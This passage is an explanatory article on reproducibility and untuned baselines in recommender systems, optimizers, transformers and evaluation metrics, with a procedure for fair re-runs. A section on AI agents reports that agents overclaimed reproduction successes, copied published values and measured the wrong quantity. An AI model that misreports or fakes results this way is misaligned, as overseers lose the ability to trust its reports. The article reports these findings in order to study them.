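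Sometimes the explanation lay in the data instead. On the MovieLens training and test files that its developers had shared, the SpectralCF method found 50% more hidden items than the best baseline. The test file contained far more popular items than a random split would. On properly random splits, SpectralCF did slightly worse than recommending the same most popular items to everyone.

Mult-VAE was the method that held up, beating the simple methods by 10 to 20%. Its recall on the Netflix data was also better than SLIM's, but the two were nearly tied on NDCG, with SLIM slightly ahead on lists of 20 (0.2473 against 0.2448).

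### Diffusion recommenders in 2023 and 2024

Benigni and colleagues wanted to know whether the field had improved. They chose four papers on diffusion recommenders from SIGIR, a leading conference on search and recommendation. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data step by step. A diffusion recommender treats a user's history as a noisy record of that person's taste and is trained to remove the noise.

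They ran each method ten times with the original code and the published settings. They also tuned 18 baselines with up to 50 trials each. A short version of the study, *Diffusion Models for Recommendation*, gives the number of baselines as 19 but lists 18. The baselines include recommending random items and recommending the most popular items, which leave little to tune. Altogether they trained 10,282 models, which took 1.87 years of computing time.

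#### A strict test of reproducibility

If $\mu$ is the mean of the ten runs and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, a published score $x$ counts as reproduced only if

$$\mu - \sigma \le x \le \mu + \sigma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma \le 0.02\,\mu$$

The second condition rejects methods whose scores vary too much between runs to be useful. For DiffRec, the earliest of the four methods, at least some of the scores were reproduced in 8 of 16 configurations. For CF-Diff, 1 of 12 scores was reproduced, and for GiffCF, 1 of 18. For DDRM, scores were reproduced in 3 of 36 configurations. In the journal version, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2026) report that 25% of the results were fully reproducible.

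The 25% figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the results were wrong, because even sound scores would not reach 100%. If a paper honestly reports a single run, and scores follow a normal distribution, that run will fall within one standard deviation of the mean of ten others only about 63% of the time. More than a third of sound scores would therefore fail the test. Very stable methods can also fail because of small differences. One version of DiffRec had a published NDCG of 0.0369 and a re-run score of 0.0364 ± 0.0003, which counts as a failure although the difference is 1.4%. Still, 25% is low, and some gaps are much larger than chance would explain.

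#### What the tuned baselines did

These are NDCG scores for lists of ten:

| Method and dataset | Published | Re-run | A tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRec, Amazon-Books | 0.0451 | 0.0450 ± 0.0003 | 0.0743 (ItemKNN) |
| T-DiffRec, Amazon-Books | 0.0565 | 0.0566 ± 0.0001 | 0.0743 (ItemKNN) |
| CF-Diff, Yelp | 0.0368 | 0.0401 ± 0.0004 | 0.0463 (GF-CF) |
| GiffCF, MovieLens 1M | 0.0962 | 0.0842 ± 0.0121 | 0.0922 (RP³β) |

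T-DiffRec, a variant of DiffRec that accounts for the order of a user's choices, is almost fully reproducible, yet ItemKNN, a method from 2001, beats it by 31%. Checking the numbers in the DiffRec paper could not have revealed this.

Carefully tuning the paper's own baselines would have exposed only part of the problem. One of them, MultVAE (called Mult-VAE in the earlier studies), scores 0.0527 after tuning, more than DiffRec but less than T-DiffRec. Another, MF-BPR, scores only 0.0275 even when tuned. The comparison left out ItemKNN, the strongest competing method. Authors therefore need to include strong baselines as well as tune them.

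GiffCF's published score on MovieLens is higher than that of every baseline in the study's main table, but its average score across re-runs is not, and single runs vary enormously. The GiffCF paper reports that the method was tuned on the test set. When Benigni and colleagues tuned it again on validation data, its score fell to 0.0712 ± 0.0204. They attribute the drop to the original tuning on test data. Their own search may also have chosen poor settings, because when runs vary this much, a search can easily pick settings that scored well once by chance.

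The abstract of the journal version states that tuned simpler baselines consistently exceed the scores in the original papers. In the 2025 version, however, GiffCF's published scores on MovieLens are a clear exception, and those on Yelp are competitive with or better than all the baselines. It is safer to say that in the re-run, each paper had at least one baseline that matched or beat its diffusion model.

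#### Did the diffusion models get a fair chance?

Each baseline got up to 50 tuning trials, while the diffusion models mostly ran with their published settings, so the effort was again unequal, this time in favour of the older methods. Benigni and colleagues concede that more tuning might improve DiffRec. They also argue that the published settings are unlikely to be the best, because researchers who had faced stronger baselines would have worked harder on their own method.

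They defend the design by saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes a new method. This argument convincingly supports the claim that the original experiments failed to show an advance, because the settings came from the original authors, who had every reason to choose good ones for the same datasets. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion that diffusion models are worse recommenders. The study's abstract says that simpler models consistently outperform them, but its main text is more careful on this point.

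The baselines may also have performed below their potential. Benigni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which BPR, a method from 2009, matched recent systems once it was properly implemented and tuned. But their own tuned BPR finished near the bottom on all three datasets in their main tables. The data may not have suited it, or 50 tuning trials may have been too few.

Other recent studies of recommenders have reached similar conclusions. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined systems that try to infer what a user is currently looking for, and found that each performed worse than at least one traditional model. They also note that none of the papers presenting these systems had shared the code for its baselines. This omission is common. Many authors now publish the code for their own method, but readers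 also need the baseline code to check whether the baselines received equal effort.

Some results favour new methods. In a 2023 comparison of graph neural networks by Anelli and colleagues, which Benigni and colleagues summarise, traditional methods did surprisingly well on some datasets, but at least some of the complex models won on others.

### The same test in other fields

Weak baselines take different forms outside recommender systems. Many papers claim that machine learning is faster than numerical methods at solving partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of air or heat. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) reports that McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked 76 such papers and found that 60 had understated how well the numerical methods perform. Equal effort here has to include equal accuracy, because a numerical solver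 takes longer to compute a more precise answer and will look slow if it computes six correct digits while the neural network computes two.

#### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters, and AdamW has been the standard one for language models for years. Researchers usually report a new optimizer's advantage as a speedup, which is the amount of training AdamW needs to reach a certain quality divided by the amount the new optimizer needs. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how well AdamW is tuned. If the new optimizer takes 10 days and AdamW takes 11 when tuned well but 20 when tuned badly, the speedup is 1.1 over the well-tuned version and 2 over the badly tuned one.

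*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned 11 optimizers and found that most of the claimed advantage over AdamW disappeared. The best alternatives were still faster, but only by a factor of 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion parameters, the largest tested. This is a milder result than in the recommender studies, since some of the advantage remained. Rankings also changed during training, so a comparison that stops early can pick the wrong winner.

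#### Changes to the transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained them at a size of about 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. But with few exceptions the researchers kept the hyperparameters fixed, on the grounds that a good modification should help whatever the settings. The modifications therefore received less tuning effort than the standard transformer, whose settings are the product of years of use.

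They tested this objection by trying 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and 23 still did worse than the ordinary model. One variant is a small sample, but the result suggests that tuning would not have brought most of the others up to the ordinary model's level.

Some modifications did help, including the activation functions SwiGLU and GeGLU and a simpler way of normalising the model's internal values. SwiGLU and the new normalisation have since become standard, and both are part of the baseline in the follow-up, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that re-evaluation can identify real advances as well as expose false ones.

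Zhao and colleagues trained 19 newer modifications (20 models counting the baseline) at 1.2 billion parameters, again with one fixed recipe, and scored them on the average of 12 language tests. To estimate variation due to chance, they trained the baseline three times and found a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven were in between. After a correction for testing 19 modifications at once, two improvements remained significant: Softpick (0.9 points) and HybridNorm (0.7 points).

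HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have made it stable. They tested another failed modification, HyperConnections, without a part of the original design that their shared code could not accommodate, so its failure is weak evidence about the original.

The title claim is less certain than it looks, in both directions, because the significance test treats the standard deviation as known, and three baseline runs are too few to estimate it reliably. A more suitable test, which Zhao and colleagues also report for Softpick, gives $p = 0.0053$. Multiplying by 19 for the same correction gives 0.10, so not even Softpick is clearly significant.

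However, all seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, so an unlucky run could make them all look better than they are. But if scores vary by chance about as much at this size as at the smaller one, bad luck probably doesn't explain gaps that large. Several modest improvements may therefore be real, including some that looked like noise in the smaller test.

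### How far these results reach

The "11 of 12" result can't be used to estimate how many published advances are illusory, because researchers tend to examine fields they already distrust and can test only methods with working code. In the 2021 study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues got no reply about 10 of the 14 papers they could not reproduce, and those methods are missing from the count. Authors who share their code may well be more careful than average, in which case the missing papers would be worse, but nobody has tested that.

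The recommender studies are also not fully independent. Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach co-wrote all four described above, and the diffusion study reuses the evaluation software and search ranges of the earlier ones. If that software handled some type of neural method badly, the same error would appear in each study. Jannach also co-wrote an editorial calling for stricter standards on baseline tuning, published in the same journal issue as the diffusion study (*ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3*, 2026). This doesn't make the results wrong, and the code is public, but a replication by a team with no stake in the outcome would be stronger evidence than a fifth study by the same researchers.

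Replies from the original researchers are a useful safeguard. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the group's code, and the six who answered all confirmed that it was correct. The NeuRec team tried to help but could not explain why rerunning the recommender did not reproduce its published scores. The SpectralCF team did not explain its unusual test file.

Losing to "at least one of 18 baselines" refutes a claim to have beaten them all, but it doesn't show that the new method is worse than its rivals. If all 19 methods were equally good and differed only by luck, the new one would come first only about once in 19 tries. The size of the gaps, such as ItemKNN's 31%, is stronger evidence, as is CF-Diff's loss to at least four baselines on every dataset and metric.

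The winning baseline also changes from one dataset to the next. ItemKNN won on Amazon-Books, but other methods did better on Yelp and MovieLens. Somebody picking a method in advance doesn't know which baseline will win, so the studies don't show that any single simple method is the better choice everywhere.

Finally, a team that re-runs ten methods and confirms the published ranking has a less interesting result to report, and may not publish it. The conference on recommender systems has had a special track for reproducibility papers since 2020, as Said and Bellogín (2026) describe in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, which should make such results easier to publish. But the titles of published studies in this area include the words "worrying", "troubling" and "concerning", and readers cannot tell from these studies how many re-runs confirmed earlier results but went unpublished.

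## How to re-run earlier systems, and what to do when it is impossible

A re-run can mislead readers as badly as a copied score. The team that does it may miss a setting or load the wrong model file, and its results table will only show that the rival did poorly. This procedure guards against that:

1. Choose the test items, gold answers, matching rule and metric before looking at any results.
2. Run the earlier system under its original conditions and see whether its published score returns.
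3. Run every system, old and new, under one common set of conditions.
4. Print the published and re-run scores side by side, explain any gap, and release each system's output for every item.

### Choosing the rules before the results

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether eight language models extract the same rules and conditions from a prompt each time they are asked. The score is the overlap between repeated answers, from 0 to 1. Some prompts had been through more than one round of testing, so Sarkar had to decide which round to count. Two equally defensible ways of choosing gave different scores for four of the eight models and changed the study's headline figure by 7 points. Someone who chooses after seeing both results can pick the more convenient one, perhaps without noticing.

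Scores also depend on which items each system completed. MiniMax-M2.1 came first in Sarkar's ranking with 0.96 and MiniMax-M2.7 came sixth with 0.70, but M2.1's score is based on three prompts and M2.7's on six. On the two prompts that both models completed, each had a perfect score. A team can avoid such false gaps by deciding in advance how to count failed runs.

### Bringing back the published score

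Step 2 tests the re-run. If the team reproduces the published score, it has probably set the system up properly. If it gets a lower score, it may have made a mistake and should check before publishing the number.

Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, re-ran four metrics that use BERT, an early language model, to judge machine translations. Here the metrics are the systems under test, and each one's score is the correlation between its verdicts and human ratings. The paper that introduced one of them, BaryScore, had reported a clear lead over an older one, MoverScore. The lead almost vanished when Chen and colleagues ran both:

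| Test data | Scores from | BaryScore | MoverScore | BaryScore's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | BaryScore paper | 0.773 | 0.704 | 0.069 |
| 2015 | Re-run | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.004 |
| 2016 | BaryScore paper | 0.721 | 0.657 | 0.064 |
| 2016 | Re-run | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.000 |

BaryScore's results barely changed, but MoverScore did much better than the BaryScore paper had reported. That paper doesn't give the settings used for MoverScore, so the cause of the low scores is unclear.

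Step 2 would probably have exposed the problem. The MoverScore paper reported an average of 0.743 on data from 2017. Using the paper's released script, Chen and colleagues got 0.737 and matched the published scores exactly on five of the seven language pairs. The MoverScore team told them that it had processed the text differently for the other two pairs, a detail missing from both the paper and the code. A team whose copy of MoverScore scored 0.06 too low would have seen about 0.68 on the same data and started looking for the fault.

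A reproduced score can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues reproduced the published scores of another metric, SentSim, exactly, then noticed that its code read the wrong column of the data file and compared SentSim's output with the translation model's confidence instead of with human ratings. On the six language pairs for which every method has a score, the correction lowers SentSim's average correlation from 0.50 to 0.45, below the 0.49 and 0.48 of two baselines that it had appeared to beat. Step 2 therefore shows only that a team is running the same evaluation as the original paper. Somebody still has to read the code and look at the data to find out whether that evaluation is sound.

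#### How close is close enough?

A published score will rarely return to the last decimal. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, describe any measured score $Y$ as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score of a faithful run, $D$ is the shift caused by departures from the original experiment, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The published score is also just one such measurement. Wang and colleagues estimate $\mu$ and the size of $\varepsilon$ from five careful re-runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$. A published score $p$ counts as returned if

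$$|p - \bar{x}| \le \max\left(2.78\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\; 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

The first term is about three standard deviations. For example, five runs scoring 69.6, 70.1, 70.4, 70.9 and 71.0 have a mean of 70.4 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so any published score from 68.6 to 72.2 passes.

This is far more lenient than the rule in the study of diffusion recommenders, but it can let real faults through. A published score of 72.0 passes, although a fault that lowers a baseline's score by 1.6 points could account for many reported leads. More re-runs narrow the range only to about two standard deviations, because the published score may come from a single run.

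Wang and colleagues also barred their testers from tuning a re-run towards the published score or repeating valid runs until one came close. Without that rule, a team that kept trying could reproduce almost any published score.

### Explaining the gap

For step 3, the team has to decide whether to give all systems identical settings or each its best ones, which depends on the question it wants to answer. It then has three scores for each baseline: the published one, $p$, its own under the original conditions, $r$, and its own under the common conditions, $q$. The gap between the published and the final score splits into two parts:

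$$q - p = \underbrace{(r - p)}_{\text{failure to reproduce}} + \underbrace{(q - r)}_{\text{effect of new conditions}}$$

The first part should be close to zero. If it isn't, the team should look for the cause and ask the original authors for help. The second part can be large even when nothing is wrong. MemQ's F1 dropped in the re-runs by Yuan and colleagues, and a score under the original conditions would show how much of that drop came from a faulty re-run.

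Item-level outputs let readers run paired tests such as McNemar's and re-score the systems if someone finds a grading error. Sarkar also recommends reporting the date of measurement, since a hosted model may change or become unavailable within a few months.

### Four fallbacks

When a team cannot follow the whole procedure, it should keep as much of the original system as it can. These are the fallbacks in that order:

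| Available | What to do | What a higher score for the new system shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | Re-score them with the common matching rule and metric | It gave better answers than the earlier system did when its own authors ran it |
| Trained weights | Re-run them under the common conditions | It is better than that trained model under those conditions |
| Code or a description | Retrain the method | It is better than this version of the earlier method |
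| Only a printed score | Copy the score and label it | Very little, unless the lead is larger than any plausible shift |

Even after re-scoring, the new system may win only because it had a higher token limit. But re-scoring allows a very strict version of step 2, because the original grader should give the stored outputs exactly the published score, unless that grader is a language model.

Retraining is riskier. A retrained version can stand in for the original if it reaches the published score, but if it falls well short, beating it is weak evidence that the new system is better than the original.

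Estimates of how often code is available vary. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) found public code for 40 to 50% of papers at five leading conferences, and the share fell at all five in 2025. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined 687 papers from one of those conferences, NeurIPS 2025, and found code for about 77%, but only 33% had code, data and trained weights. The *RECLAIM* count includes code in supplementary files and leaves out 313 papers that its classifier could not fully verify, which may explain much of the difference.

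### Models that disappear or change

Commercial models are a particular problem because only the provider has the weights. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In about 42% of them, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or planned to do so within the next two years. The final share will probably be higher, because the researchers counted models without an announced retirement date, such as GPT-4o, as permanent.

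Open models can disappear from a hosting service too. Four of the eight that Sarkar tested were gone from the service within ten weeks. Their weights may still be available elsewhere, but running them on different software and hardware could change the scores.

Once a commercial model is no longer available, a team can evaluate the original system only from its stored outputs. If there are none, the team can run the old and new methods on the same current model. This shows which method works better with that model, but not whether the new system beats the old one as published.

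A model can also change while its name stays the same. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, re-ran a comparison of two ways to prompt "gpt-3.5-turbo" to summarize code. The original paper doesn't give the model version, and the re-run may have used a newer one. In the re-run, the original paper's own method still narrowly beat the baseline on Java code but now lost to it on Python and PHP. Which method does better may therefore depend on the model version, even when both methods use the same one.

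Dated version names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" help if the provider keeps its promise not to change the models behind them. Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well providers keep such promises. Running all the systems within a few days of each other also helps, because they are then more likely to use the same model.

Angermeir and colleagues examined 69 studies that used OpenAI models. They could run five and fully reproduced none. In one of the five, GPT-4 had translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other programming languages, but the re-runs averaged about 52%. The original paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, and the team had to build part of the software environment themselves. To remain independent, they contacted none of the original authors. That makes sense in a study of how well papers document their work, but a team that needs a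 fair baseline should ask the original authors for the missing details. Until somebody explains the 28-point gap, a results table should not list 52% as that system's score.

### The objection from cost

Running every baseline several times under two sets of conditions is expensive, and requiring it would favour rich laboratories. The problem is worst for methods that take days to train. Systems that call a hosted model can be cheap to re-run. Angermeir and colleagues repeated four studies 30 times each and a fifth 15 times, and the model calls cost about $590 in total, though the labour of repairing other people's code probably cost more.

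Teams can also use the full procedure only for the closest rivals. A baseline that trails by 20 points can usually keep its published score, labeled as copied. But an old method may have a low published score only because nobody tuned it, as happened to ItemKNN, so teams need to choose carefully which baselines to skip.

### What AI agents can reproduce

AI agents can now do much of the installing, repairing and running. Three studies from 2026 tested them on tasks of very different difficulty:

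| Benchmark | What the agents received | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Code and data that others had already run successfully | 39 | 100% for the best agent |
| ReproBridge | Released code, for results that people had reproduced | 1,029 | 68–89% for four agents |
| RECLAIM | Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% for the best agent |
| RECLAIM | Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% for the best agent |
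| RECLAIM | No code | 33 | 15% for the best agent |

In CORE-Bench, an agent runs a paper's code and answers questions about the results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected faulty tasks in an older version of the benchmark and found that the best agents solve nearly all of its tasks. On 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, agents scored between 84 and 100%. These rates don't show how often published results can be reproduced, because the benchmark includes only code that is known to run.

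In ReproBridge, five people, who could use AI assistance, tried to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 ICML 2026 papers. They reproduced the published score for 70.3% of the results and did not reproduce it for 12.5%. They could not test the remaining 17% because files were missing, the code was faulty, or they lacked computing power or access. AI agents then attempted only the results the people had reproduced, and the best agent, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 89% of them. If it would have failed on all the others, its success rate over all 1,463 results would be about 63%.

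In each of RECLAIM's 100 tasks, an agent tries to reproduce one central result from a NeurIPS 2025 paper. The three categories of task correspond to re-running weights, retraining with the original code and retraining from a description. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method but did not reproduce the published number. RECLAIM did not filter out results that people had failed to reproduce, and no person attempted the same tasks, so some of these failures may be due to errors in the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents would probably do better than those tested.

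Rebuilding a method from a description is hard for both people and AI agents. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that human experts scored 41% on PaperBench, an earlier test of this kind, while the best agent scored 27%.

#### How the agents fail

The most common agent error in RECLAIM, in 63 runs, was to write a method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which in effect skips step 2. In CORE-Bench, 18 of 56 failures came from using the wrong metric or calculation, which can produce a believable but false baseline score.

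The agents' own reports are unreliable. Agents in RECLAIM claimed 128 successes, but a separate model that checked the logs and outputs confirmed only 73 among all the runs. In one round of ReproBridge, Gemini 3.8 Flash worked from the released code and produced 869 scores that matched the published ones. An automated auditor rejected 173 of them for faults such as copying a value or measuring something else. A second auditor rejected 119, so auditing is imperfect too. An agent that knows the published score can aim for it, so a team should withhold that score until the run is over.

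#### How much cheaper it gets

The average RECLAIM run cost $12.21 in model calls and computing. Because most runs failed, each confirmed reproduction cost $66, not counting the audit. In ReproBridge, the model calls for one paper cost $11 to $97, depending on the agent, and computing was an additional cost.

Wang and colleagues also had an agent turn each paper's code into a package with repaired code, installation scripts, a launcher for each experiment and a written guide. With these packages, the average success rate of four agents rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, and their model calls cost about a fifth less. A package costs about $140 per paper to make, which they calculate the savings would repay after 8 to 13 uses with the three Claude models tested. They give no figure for Gemini, but its calls are so cheap that repayment would take about 76 uses. The higher success rate is therefore a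 better reason to make a package than the savings.

Agents also saved people time in a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues. Five researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, and sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long as those with one. The agent needed no help in 19 of 25 sessions. The true saving may be larger, because five of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit. However, the participants were co-authors of the study, and nobody verified that the reproduced results were correct.

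These figures weaken the objection about cost, at least for papers with working code. But all three benchmarks test whether an agent can reproduce a published result, which is step 2. Step 3 has no published result that would reveal an agent's mistake, so a person still has to check that every system ran as intended, although a working installation makes the step much quicker.

### Verifiability as a substitute

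Some authors can't or won't release their systems. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that conferences should at least make these authors' results verifiable. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments. Once that had become routine, they would also submit their system's output files and the code that computes the metric. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper and run the metric code. The conference would publish this material with a rating showing whether it agrees with the paper, disagrees with it, is inconclusive or is unavailable. Authors could ask for an exemption, for instance if their data are private or their output files are too large.

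The extra work seems manageable, since five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes to check a short evaluation script and 45 to 60 minutes to check a longer one. Publishing outputs would also let later teams re-score many baselines whose scores they can now only copy.

Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that authors could forge the files and that logs don't fully rule out leaks of test data into training. The checks also don't show whether the comparison was fair to the baselines. For example, MoverScore's low scores in the BaryScore paper would have passed the checks if they came from genuine runs.

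The proposal also encourages authors to separate verified baselines from unverified ones in their tables. Some researchers never compare against a paper that has no code. That keeps doubtful numbers out of a table, but it also gives authors an excuse to leave out a strong competing system.

### A table with honest labels

Suppose that the authors of a new KGQA system, A, compare it with four baselines on all 1,639 WebQSP test questions. They print these macro F1 scores, which are invented:

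| System | Published | Original conditions, repeated | Common conditions | A's lead (95% interval) | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 78.0 | – | New system, run by its authors |
| B | 74.1 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 2.8 (1.1 to 4.5) | Re-run from released weights |
| C | 77.5 | 77.5 | 76.8 | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) | Released outputs, re-scored |
| D | 79.0 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 6.5 (4.4 to 8.6) | Retrained from a description |
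| E | 76.0 | – | – | – | Copied; model withdrawn, no outputs released |

The comparison between A and B is valid. Re-running B reproduced its published score, both systems ran under the same conditions, and the confidence interval for A's lead in a paired comparison excludes zero.

A and C can be compared using the answers C gave when its own authors ran it, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the table doesn't show which is better. It also doesn't show how C would do with A's prompts and token limit.

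A clearly beats the retrained version of D, but that is weak evidence that it beats the original. The retrained version scored 7.5 points below the published 79.0, and 7.1 of those points were already missing under the original conditions, so probably either the retrained version is faulty or the published score is too high. The authors therefore cannot claim that A beats D, and readers cannot conclude from the published score that D is better, because it was measured under different conditions.

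A's score is two points higher than E's, but a difference in grading or test questions could easily explain the gap, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better. The authors can write that A beats B, but not that A is the best of the five.
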